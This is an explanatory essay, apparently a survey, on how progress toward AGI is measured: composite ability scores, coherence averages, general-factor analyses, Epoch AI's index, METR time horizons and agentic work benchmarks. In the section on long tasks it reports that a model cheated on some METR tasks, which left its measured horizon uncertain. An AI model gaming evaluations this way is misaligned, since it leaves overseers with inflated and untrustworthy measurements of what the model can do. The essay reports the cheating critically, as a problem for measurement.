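The opposing view is that a workaround counts as an ability if it works. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Google DeepMind's March 2026 paper, judges systems by what they accomplish, regardless of how. It recommends testing a whole system with its built-in tools, because users will have those tools and developers often don't disclose how the parts fit together. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on ARC-AGI-3 with a harness that preserved its reasoning, which shows how much a workaround can achieve.

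The DeepMind researchers admit that, under their approach, a model becomes more "intelligent" when someone improves its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Also, if a model can search the internet during a history quiz, the quiz no longer measures what the model remembers. They suggest deciding which tools to allow for each test, and giving the people in the comparison the same tools.

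Hendrycks and colleagues do not apply their own principle everywhere. They allow internet search in the current affairs test, and they give points for generating detailed pictures, although they acknowledge that people often need tools to make them.

Experiments can settle part of the disagreement. For a lawyer's assistant on one case, rereading the whole file may be as good as remembering it. Over a year of cases, the record might become too long to reread, and an assistant with only notes might miss lessons that nobody wrote down. If a system with notes did as well after a year as a trainee who had learned from the same cases, it would be hard to call its memory an illusion. A 48-hour test with tools switched off can't show whether a system would do that well.

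### A measure that penalises uneven profiles

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their total can mislead. A model could score 90% with no ability to store memories, and would be badly impaired all the same. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, tries to build this concern into the score by replacing the ordinary average with a family of averages called generalised means:

M(p) = [(s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) ÷ n]^(1/p)

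The values s₁ to sₙ are the scores for the n abilities, each out of 100. The exponent p controls how far a high score can make up for a low one. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. When p is 0, the formula is undefined, and the geometric mean (the nth root of the product of the n scores) replaces it. When p is −1, the formula gives the harmonic mean, which penalizes low scores even more. For scores of 100 and 25, the three averages are 62.5, 50 and 40, while for two scores of 62.5, all three are 62.5.

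GPT-5's ten scores, each out of 100, are 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30. Their ordinary average is 57. When p is ½, the formula averages the square roots of the scores, which gives about 7.0, then squares that to get 49. When p is 0, the mean is zero because it depends on the product of the scores, and one score is zero. The mean is also zero for every negative p.

Fourati's overall score is the average of M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1. GPT-5 scores 24% and GPT-4 scores 7% on this measure. Fourati starts from an ordinary average of 58% for GPT-5, one point higher than the published total. A single zero makes M(p) zero for every p from −1 to 0, so a model with nine perfect scores and one zero would get 90% from the ordinary average but less than 40% from this one.

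To keep the formula from breaking down, Fourati replaces each zero with a tiny positive number, which is why GPT-5's geometric mean in the paper is 16 and not 0. The result depends heavily on the number chosen. A number a hundred times smaller would give about 10. If GPT-5 had scored 1 out of 100 for memory storage instead of 0, its geometric mean would be 39. This sensitivity is a serious weakness, because no grader could reliably tell a score of 0 from a score of 1.

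Fourati also considers a hypothetical successor that scores 30 for memory storage and is otherwise identical to GPT-5. Its ordinary average would be 60, only three points higher, but its coherence score would more than double, to about 54. Whether that jump is reasonable depends on how much the other abilities rely on memory storage. Fourati argues that human abilities depend on one another, and that a complex system is often limited by its weakest part. This is persuasive for an assistant that has to learn a job over several months, but less so for a task like summarising a contract, which requires no memory of earlier sessions.

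The measure would also give strange results for people. A profoundly deaf person who does not speak could score zero for auditory processing. Their coherence score would then be below 40% however well they did on the other nine abilities, yet nobody would conclude that their intelligence was narrow.

As supporting evidence, Fourati points out that versions of GPT-5 scored 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, which is closer to GPT-5's coherence score of 24% than to 58%. The match now looks like a coincidence, because Claude Opus 5 has since scored 90.4% on those puzzles, and its coherence score would be below 40% if it still got zero for memory storage.

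The result also depends on how finely one divides the abilities. GPT-5 scores 70 out of 100 for on-the-spot reasoning, but it scored zero on one of the five parts, adapting to a changed rule. Fourati's geometric mean of the five parts is only 5. Nearly any broad ability will include a zero if the tests are specific enough, so this kind of average can make almost any system look incompetent. The full list of scores avoids this problem and shows where a model is weak. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend reporting it alongside the total.

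### Weights, graders and human norms

The equal weights are the easiest part of the AGI score to criticise. Hendrycks and colleagues call them one of many reasonable choices. They gave reasoning no extra weight because it may not predict AI's results on other tests as strongly as it predicts people's. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) uses the same theory of human abilities but gives half of its generality score to the senses and movement, so a model with perfect reasoning and language but no senses or body would get 50%. Smaller changes to the weights have little effect. Doubling the weight of memory storage would lower GPT-5's total from 57% to 52%, and leaving out speed would raise it to 60%.

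The graders' judgement may matter more. Under the rules, a score above 95% on GSM8K is sufficient for full marks in arithmetic. GPT-4 scored 92% and still received full marks. That may be correct, because graders can use other evidence, but another grader could reasonably have deducted a point. The steps between marks are also large. A model proficient at four of the five perception tasks gets the same two points as a model proficient at one.

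Relying on judgement prevents developers from raising the score just by training on a known set of questions. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* adds that the ten abilities come from an existing theory, so nobody can quietly drop one after seeing a model fail it. It distinguishes this list from the choices Hendrycks and colleagues had to make for AI, such as how to adapt the tests and weight the results, and says they need to disclose and defend those choices.

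A deeper objection is that psychologists validated these tests on people. Repeating a list of words in a new order tests working memory in a person, who has to hold the words in mind, but a language model has the list in its input throughout. GPT-4's full marks for working memory with text therefore do not show that it has the ability the test measures in people. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues that CHC theory can help a tester choose varied tasks, but that this does not prove that abilities correlate in machines as they do in humans. It also cites evidence that rankings of language models on human psychological tests did not match rankings of their behaviour on related tasks. Some of those tests measured attitudes such as sexism, so the finding applies less directly to tests of skill.

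The comparison with a "well-educated adult" is also imprecise. Full marks for induction require a result at or above the 90th percentile, which most educated adults would not reach. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that 100% represents someone highly proficient in every area tested. They publish totals for two models but none for people, so the gap between GPT-5 and an actual well-educated adult is unknown, though it is probably less than 43 points.

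CHC theory includes speed among human abilities, but a model's speed depends partly on its hardware. If OpenAI moved GPT-5 to slower servers, the model could lose points without reasoning any worse. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* more sensibly leaves speed out of its list of abilities and recommends that testers measure it separately. Speed still matters in use, since a self-driving car must recognise a hazard in time to avoid it.

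### Google DeepMind's framework

The DeepMind paper proposes a different set of ten abilities, which it calls faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. Metacognition is the ability to monitor one's own thinking, for example by noticing that an answer is a guess. Executive functions include planning and resisting a tempting but wrong response. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones. The set does not include separate faculties for mathematics or reading.

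Evaluation has three steps:

1. Test the system on many tasks for each faculty, using private questions and independent checks.
2. Give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a large sample of adults who have finished secondary school and are representative of the population.
3. For each faculty, work out what percentage of those people the system outperforms.

A system might beat 95% of people at reasoning and 20% at learning. There is no overall score, so a high score in reasoning can't offset a low one in learning. The DeepMind researchers expect a system with a serious weakness in any faculty to fail at some real tasks that most people can do. They acknowledge that researchers still need to test how each faculty relates to practical work.

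This design answers several objections to the AGI score, particularly the lack of a measured human baseline, but it is still a plan. The three profiles in the paper describe hypothetical systems, and the researchers found large gaps in existing tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. The post announcing *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* launched a contest on the data-science site Kaggle to create the missing tests.

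### The age of the 57% figure

Nobody appears to have published an AGI score for a model from 2026. In August 2026, the project website of Hendrycks and colleagues still showed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, from November, relied on their figures. The 57% is a 2025 result for a model no longer close to the best.

Newer models would almost certainly score higher, but their progress on other benchmarks is a poor guide to how much higher. Hendrycks and colleagues relate ARC-AGI-3 to a card-sorting test in which the rule changes without warning. That test is worth only one point, so the huge rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores during 2026 might barely change the total. Of the 43 points GPT-5 missed, ten were for memory storage, seven for speed, and six each for working memory, memory retrieval and vision.

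When the score came out, Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. Newer models made Khoja more confident in this forecast, according to a later note on Khoja and Hiscott's essay. A model with perfect scores in every ability except memory storage would score only 90%, so it would also need more than half of the memory storage points to pass 95%.

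## Statistical studies of whether one general ability explains scores

The AGI score takes its ten abilities from a theory of human cognition. Several researchers have tried to determine statistically whether models that are strong in one of these abilities also tend to be strong in the others, treating each model as a participant in a psychological study.

### What psychologists mean by "general"

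People who reason well usually have a good vocabulary too. Almost all cognitive abilities are positively related in this way, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Cognitive Abilities Seem to Reinforce Each Other in Adolescence*, so psychologists can summarise much of a person's performance in one general factor, called g. Charles Spearman proposed it in 1904. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) reports that, in people, two tests typically have a correlation of 0.45 to 0.50 on average, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, and that g typically accounts for 40% to 50% of the variation in scores.

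"General" here describes a pattern of correlations between test scores across a group of test takers, not how much any of them can do. A class of six-year-olds can show a strong general factor even if none can do algebra. Gignac and Szodorai (2024) draw a parallel with AI in *Defining Intelligence*, and Ilić and Gignac explain their proposal that "artificial general intelligence" should refer to this pattern, at any level of ability. Under this definition, a population of weak models could qualify, and nobody could determine whether GPT-4 qualifies by testing it alone, because a correlation needs more than one test taker.

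Psychologists also disagree about what g is. It could be a real capacity that helps with every test, such as the speed or efficiency of the brain, or only a summary of the correlations between scores. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson pointed out that if each test draws on a sample of many small abilities, the samples will overlap, so scores will correlate even if no single ability affects them all. Another theory is that abilities help one another to develop, as when reading builds vocabulary and vocabulary makes reading easier.

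### Extracting a factor from a table of scores

Principal component analysis is the simplest way to find such a factor. The percentages in this table are invented:

| Model | Law | Mathematics | Coding | General score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 10 | 30 | −2.2 |
| B | 50 | 30 | 40 | −0.7 |
| C | 60 | 20 | 60 | 0.0 |
| D | 70 | 40 | 50 | 0.7 |
| E | 80 | 50 | 70 | 2.2 |

The analyst first rescales each test so that its average is 0 and its variance, a measure of spread, is 1. This makes the hard mathematics test count as much as the easier law test. The three tests now have a total variance of 3. Law scores correlate at 0.9 with scores on each of the other two tests, which correlate at 0.7 with each other.

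The method then finds the weighted sum of the three tests that varies most from model to model, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. The weights are 0.61 for law and 0.56 for each of the others. This sum is the general score, and its variance is 2.67, or 89% of the total. Most of the rest comes from differences between mathematics and coding scores, as with C, which is above average at coding and below average at mathematics.

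With three unrelated tests and enough models to rule out chance patterns, the largest component would account for about a third of the variance. With five tests, it would account for about a fifth. A share of 89% means that one number per model reproduces most of the table.

### The factor in 591 models

Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 language models listed in March 2024 on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Many were near copies, since anyone can slightly adjust a published model and upload it under a new name. Copies would inflate the correlations, so they filtered the list strictly, which left 591 models. Half of these had about 7 billion parameters or fewer, so the sample represents small open models much better than it represents GPT-4.

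The models' scores on 12 text tests were all positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.73, and a general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance. Both figures are well above those for humans. One reason is that tests of models contain more questions and models don't get tired, so luck has less effect on their scores. This can't fully explain the gap, because the average correlation among the six shortest tests was still 0.63.

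The tests were also more alike than those in a human battery would be. Nine of the 12 came from MMLU, and none measured spatial ability, memory or speed. Ilić and Gignac respond that even the verbal tests in a standard human battery correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60. They had expected four groups of abilities beneath the general factor, in line with Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, but that model failed. The model that fitted had only one such group, which combined knowledge with reading.

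They doubt that the factor should be called intelligence. In 2011 the psychologist Douglas Detterman made a similar objection about Watson, which IBM had built to answer questions from the quiz show Jeopardy! and which had beaten two of the show's champions. Gignac and Szodorai argue that the way developers train and test AI is likely to produce achievement or expertise rather than intelligence. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* also attributes that conclusion to Ilić and Gignac's study, but Ilić and Gignac leave the question open. Their data could hardly settle it, because a model would score higher on all the tests whether it had trained on more of everything or learned more efficiently.

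*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found much the same pattern in results for 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks, with one factor accounting for 75% of the variance. The paper presents this partly as a criticism of the benchmarks, because many of them seem to measure the same thing.

### A factor that may be weakening

David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute asked in April 2026 whether the pattern had changed over time. Krakauer collected published scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Only 19 had results on all five main benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K, MATH, GPQA Diamond and HumanEval. Among those 19, the first component accounted for 90% of the variance. GPT-4 scores 58 and GPT-4o scores 86 on a scale from 0 (Llama 2 70B Chat, the weakest of the 19) to 100 (o1-preview, the strongest).

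Krakauer then dropped GPQA Diamond and analysed each period separately:

| Period | Models | Share of variance, four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024, with reasoning models | 4 | 64% |

The 64% figure comes from only four models, which is too few for a significance test, and one unusual model could have produced it. The fall between the first two periods has more support because it also appears across all five benchmarks, from 92% to 77%, though with only seven models in each period.

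Krakauer attributes this to developers no longer following the same approach. In GPT-4's first year, nearly all of them were building larger networks and training them on more text, which improved all abilities together. Later, some concentrated on code and others on long reasoning.

Saturation could produce the same fall. When good models all score near the top of tests such as GSM8K and MMLU, the small remaining differences come more from luck and faulty questions, which don't correlate with anything. Krakauer recognises that saturated benchmarks are useless for this kind of analysis but does not show how much of the fall they caused.

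Krakauer also removed the general component and examined the correlations that remained. MATH and GPQA Diamond were positively correlated, as were GSM8K and HumanEval, but the two pairs were negatively correlated with each other. Krakauer interprets this as a trade-off, in which models gain one kind of skill while losing some of another. However, some of the negative correlation comes from subtracting the general score, because a model's remaining deviations on the five tests must then roughly cancel out. With five tests, this alone would make the average correlation about −0.25, and Krakauer's average was −0.24. Which benchmarks pair up is still informative, but the negative correlations are weak evidence that getting better at reasoning makes a model worse at anything else.

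All five benchmarks are text-only, as are the 12 that Ilić and Gignac used, so these results cannot show whether visual skill belongs to the same general factor. There is some reason to doubt that it does, because GPT-4o beat GPT-4V on *BLINK* overall but did worse on its counting questions.

### Putting every model on one line

If one number per model reproduces most of a table of benchmark scores, it can also help estimate the missing scores. No model has been tested on every benchmark, and the benchmarks that separated models in 2023 are too easy for those of 2026. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) measures model capability and benchmark difficulty on a single scale. The method is close to item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who took different exams. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared through other models that share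 benchmarks with both.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index applies this method to 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, which is its score on the index, and D is the benchmark's difficulty. When they are equal, the expected score is 50%. The slope α sets how sharply scores rise as C passes D. Epoch AI estimates all three using only benchmark scores, not release dates or training computation.

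Two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, show what the slope does. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. The first and last rows below apply the formula to GPT-4 and to the best model of late 2026:

| Score on the index | Expected on WeirdML | Expected on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 122 (GPT-4) | 13% | 1% |
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
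| 150 (GPT-5) | 59% | 72% |
| 173 (best listed) | 90% | Over 99% |

Epoch AI's fitted curve predicts that GPT-4o, with a score of 129, would get about 3% on ARC-AGI. It got about 5%, which is a good match, but this is not an independent test if Epoch AI used the same result to fit the curve.

An old model's score can change when Epoch AI adds data and recalculates. In a table from around August 2026, GPT-4 scored 126, up from 122, with a 90% interval of 121 to 130. This overlaps with GPT-4o's interval of 125 to 131, so the index can't reliably rank models within the GPT-4 class. It easily separates generations, though. Claude Fable 5 scored 162, with an interval of 159 to 166.

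Epoch AI intends the scale to be linear, so that a ten-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on it, but equal gains in score may not bring equal gains in practical usefulness. When the index was launched, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, the 51 points between GPT-4 and today's leader would mean about ten doublings. The longest time horizon in Epoch AI's database is about 195 times GPT-4's, or fewer than eight doublings.

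The index also has the faults of its benchmarks. Developers can optimise for particular tests, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. A single score also hides differences between a model's abilities. For example, a model could score 160 on Epoch AI's separate mathematics index but 155 overall because it does less well in other areas.

One number can summarise today's models because they have similar strengths and weaknesses, but it does not work for a test taker with a different profile, such as a person. Adults easily beat Gemini 3 Pro on BabyVision's puzzles, which would place them far above that model's score of 153. But most adults would do badly on the postgraduate science questions in GPQA Diamond, which would place them far below it.

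### Predicting success on a single question

Zhou and colleagues took nearly the opposite approach in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025). They described each question by what it demands, using 18 scales that include logical reasoning, attention and knowledge of the natural sciences. A question about contract law might rate high on knowledge of the social sciences and low on arithmetic. GPT-4o followed written rules to rate about 16,000 questions from 20 benchmarks on these scales.

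A model's results on those questions then give it a profile of its ability on each scale, defined as the level of demand at which it succeeds about half the time. A separate program learns to predict from a question's 18 ratings whether a given model will answer it correctly. Its predictions were right about 88% of the time for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B.

How good that is depends on how often the model succeeds anyway. If a model answered 80% of the questions correctly, someone who always predicted success would be right 80% of the time. The profile's greater advantage is that it can show where a model becomes unreliable, such as above a certain level of reasoning or in a certain field, whereas a score of 129 on Epoch AI's index doesn't indicate which questions the model will get wrong. However, the method can only find limits that its scales describe, and it depends on GPT-4o rating the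 questions sensibly.

### Why scores rise together

The general factor in models could come from a shared ability, such as skill at following a chain of reasoning, that helps with law, mathematics and code. Several other causes would produce the same pattern of scores.

One possible explanation for the correlations is progress over time. A model from 2025 is better than one from 2023 at nearly everything, so any two tests will correlate if the sample covers both years. Krakauer checked this by subtracting from each score the amount that a straight-line trend predicted for the model's release date. The share explained by a single factor on five benchmarks fell from 90% to 77%, and every correlation stayed positive. Progress over time therefore explains some of the factor but not most of it.

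Adjusting for release date doesn't remove differences in resources. Two models released in the same month can differ greatly in size and in the amount and quality of their training data, and a richer developer can improve all of these at once. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, the number of parameters correlated at 0.54 with the general factor, with the largest gains below about 10 billion parameters. Developers also train on much of the same internet text and aim for high scores on the same well-known benchmarks. A model trained on more textbooks would do better in both law and medicine even if its knowledge of each were entirely separate.

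Changing one thing and measuring what else improves is a better test of a general ability than correlating scores. OpenAI's first reasoning models come close to such an experiment, because o1 far outscored GPT-4o despite having almost the same loss. If training in reasoning was the main difference between them, it raised scores on many benchmarks at once, as we would expect if the benchmarks relied on a shared ability. However, extended reasoning made almost no difference to how well models judged lines and circles.

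Even if models share a real general ability, they could still have large gaps. Suppose the five invented models also take a test of counting cars in photographs and score 2%, 3%, 4%, 5% and 6%. Their order is the same as in law, and rescaling removes the difference in level between the two tests. The first component's share would rise from 89% to 91%. If all five had scored zero, the test would have no variance and would drop out of the analysis. The same would happen to long-term memory storage in a comparison of GPT-4 and GPT-5, because both scored zero.

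## Long tasks and real work

Most benchmark questions are clearly written and take a person a few minutes, whereas a job can take weeks and includes finding out what the client wants. A model could therefore score well in law, mathematics and coding and still be of limited use in all three, because it does poorly on long or messy tasks. The length and messiness of the work would then limit it more than the subject.

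### METR's time horizon

METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the group pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do its tasks as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so a task that one person finishes in one hour and another in four counts as a two-hour task. METR then runs a model on each task six times and fits a curve of success against task length. The model's 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. The horizon refers to human working time, and models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

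*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) puts GPT-4's horizon at 4 minutes, a little below the figure in Epoch AI's database. When Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure, the best models' horizon had reached about 50 minutes, after doubling roughly every seven months since 2019. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR estimated the horizon of a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at about 16 hours for 50% success and 3.1 hours for 80%.

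Those two Mythos figures are enough to draw an approximate version of its curve:

success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ 16)^0.84)

Here t is the task's length in hours, and the exponent 0.84 makes the curve pass through 80% at 3.1 hours. The formula gives a success rate of 91% on one-hour tasks and 32% on 40-hour tasks. The rate reaches 99% only when tasks are as short as about four minutes, which is roughly the length of task that GPT-4 completed half the time.

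Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success rate does not measure reliability, which he considers the main problem with these models. The four-minute figure supports him, though it relies on extrapolating the curve a long way. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because estimating one would require many more short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. It expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace, since the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates.

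### Longer or just harder

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) suggests that models often fail because they struggle to string many actions together, more than because they lack the skill or knowledge for any single step. Task length can't be the whole explanation, though, because GPT-5's success rate varied widely among tasks of similar length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, a range that includes its 50% time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. With an even chance on each of six attempts, it would have had such all-or-nothing results on only about 3% of tasks.

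Length is an especially poor guide to the difficulty of short tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking a person 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon falls within this two-to-30-minute range, so a slightly better model could have had a much longer horizon.

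Time horizons also vary by field. METR's tasks are nearly all about software, machine learning or cybersecurity. When METR looked at other fields, it found similar exponential growth but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

### Running out of long tasks

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the task set it used until November 2026. Only five of the 228 tasks take people that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Cotra, who works at METR, adds that the human completion times for long tasks are more often guesses.

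Cheating can make the result even less certain. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks, so METR calculated the model's horizon in three ways. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left those attempts out, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November with a new set that includes much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. Most of the human times in the new set are estimates, so the one-week figure is less certain than the two-hour figure for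 GPT-5.

### Computer use and professional projects

Other tests cover a wider range of work. In OSWorld, a model controls a real computer to complete short jobs in ordinary software. In June, *OSWorld2.0* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduced 108 longer workflows, which take people a median of about 1.6 hours. It reports that Claude Opus 4.7 needed an average of 318 tool calls, such as clicks or commands, per workflow.

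Agents' Last Exam is a benchmark of more than 1,500 tasks from 55 fields. Snorkel AI, which helped create it, explains in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) that each task begins as a project an expert has already delivered. The benchmark's designers turn the project into a test that a program can grade, give the model a real machine and score the files it leaves behind. Examples in Berkeley RDI's *Agents' Last Exam* include animation in Adobe After Effects and 3D modelling in Siemens NX.

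The Remote Labor Index, by Hendrycks and others at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, uses human judges instead. Its 240 freelance projects are worth $600 each on average and include work in architecture, graphic design, audio and data analysis. A model succeeds on a project if the judges consider its work at least as good as a paid professional's.

| Test | Human standard | Best recent score found |
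|---|---|---|
| OSWorld, verified version | People complete 72.4% of tasks | 82.8% (Claude Opus 4.7) |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Checkpoints for a correct result | 72.6% (GPT-6 Astra, offline tasks) |
| Agents' Last Exam | An expert's delivered project | 38.2% passed (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| Remote Labor Index | A paid professional's work | 16.1% (Claude Fable 5) |

The OSWorld figures are from gentic.news. Changes to the harness, including a repaired zoom tool and a higher output limit per turn, contributed to Opus 4.7's score.

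According to Epoch AI, OSWorld 2.0 measures both the share of tasks a model completes in full and the average share of checkpoints it satisfies. A model that satisfied seven of ten equally weighted checkpoints on every task would score 0% on the first measure and 70% on the second. OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, at about 40 minutes per task, and Digitalic's *GPT-6 Astra* notes that this covers only the tasks that can run offline. The 72.6% is probably the average share of checkpoints satisfied, because GPT-5.5 levelled off near 13% in June, apparently counting only tasks completed in full.

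Astra's widely quoted 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam is also a partial score. On Snorkel AI's leaderboard, it passed 34.2% of tasks, while Opus 5.5 passed 38.2% and had a partial score of 63.2%. The pass rate is the better guide to whether a model could replace the expert, because a client who needs a complete animation might have no use for one that is 60% finished. The partial score is more useful for estimating how much work a model could save the expert.

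The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% when the benchmark launched in 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026, according to The Decoder. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. Newer models may well do better.

As the scores in the table fall, the tasks get longer and untidier, but they also move from office software to architecture and video, where a model needs good visual perception. The standard also rises from completing a task to matching a professional, so length and untidiness may not explain the whole drop.

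The mistakes models made on OSWorld 2.0 are better evidence about how a task's length and untidiness affect them. *OSWorld2.0* reports that models could usually handle the controls and the code, but they lost track of constraints, missed information that arrived partway through, guessed when they should have asked the user, and did not check their work. Models could make any of these mistakes in any subject.

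### The Bun port

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, July 2026) describes a much larger job. Bun is a set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move its code from the programming language Zig to Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had been causing crashes. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, which Sumner estimated would take a small team a full year to rewrite, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*. Claude did it in 11 days under Sumner's supervision.

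Sumner first discussed the plan with Claude for about three hours. *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (akitaonrails, 2026) lists the next steps, which included a written guide to the port, a table recording how long each piece of memory had to stay in use, and a trial run on three files. Willison (2026) also mentions adversarial review, in which reviewers look for faults in finished work, and calls the project an extremely sophisticated piece of engineering with agents.

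The port shows that, under these conditions, current models can do coding that would take a team a year, which would have been hard to believe of GPT-4. It doesn't show how often such projects succeed, because people are less likely to write about the ones they abandon. Sumner also had unusual advantages. He had worked on Bun since 2021, and he works at Anthropic, which gave him a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. We can't tell from one success how much a less experienced supervisor would have achieved.

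The old program already defined what the port should do, so Sumner did not have to decide what to build. Much of the work could also be split up by file. METR would not count 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could each do one. For the same reason, a team-year of porting is not comparable to a time horizon of one year.

### From test tasks to work

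METR's tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, and a program scores most of them. Lee points out that tasks at work often depend on other tasks and other people, that the goal can change along the way, and that colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good.

Models do worse as tasks become more like real work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that no model exceeded a 30% success rate on the messier half of METR's original tasks. METR also found that success rates drop substantially when people judge the whole work and not just whether it passes automatic tests. Code that passes every test can still be too confusing for a colleague to maintain.

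The best figures from actual work come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which estimates how often coding agents succeed at tasks that the company's researchers give them:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

The agents still failed at more than half of two-to-four-hour tasks in October, a month after OpenAI released a model with a time horizon of about a week on METR's tasks. But the agents' success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks had doubled in seven months.

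In a rough comparison using OpenAI's figures, success varied far more with the kind of work than with its length. The October success rate was 11 percentage points lower on four-to-eight-hour tasks than on two-to-four-hour ones. Across kinds of work, success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the software that serves finished models to users. Monitoring tasks may also be shorter, which could explain part of that gap. But all of these tasks belong to AI research, so a model's performance can vary widely even within one field.

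Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that between January and July, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks required at least one human intervention. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work that looks complete can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

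Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses company data to calculate time horizons for real work. At 80% success, the horizons are about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. Horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 41 and 33 times longer, or roughly six and nine hours.

Part of that gap arises because METR times newcomers to a task, while the companies estimate the time for staff who know the project. Naam cites an estimate that someone with that knowledge can be up to ten times faster. If so, a task that takes an OpenAI researcher 16 minutes might take one of METR's contractors nearly three hours, and the gap would shrink from 33-fold to about threefold. The remaining difference could come from untidiness, errors in the extrapolation, or both.

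Open-ended research is even harder to score. In one METR test, models tried to speed up the training of a small language model that volunteers had already spent about two years optimising. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, human contributors spend roughly $2,500 worth of time per 1% improvement. With up to $10,000 per attempt, GPT-5.5 sped up training by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%, while two older models made no improvement. This suggests that people were still better value at larger budgets, although METR considers the human cost very uncertain.

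METR's November update also asked models to design evaluations that its researchers could use. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff found none of the designs useful. Still, METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, when every model a year earlier had been clearly below it. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR has only a few tasks like these, so it is hard to predict how quickly models will improve at them.

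*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a similar trial, in which Epoch AI gave six models tasks that its own staff do. None of the models, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, met the standard the organisation expects of an employee.

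## The argument over whether current systems are already general

Models that fall short of what Epoch AI expects of an employee can still do a wide variety of other things, and some researchers think this variety already makes them general. They cite successes in many different fields. The strength of this evidence depends on how they chose the examples and what they mean by "general".

### Microsoft's "Sparks" paper

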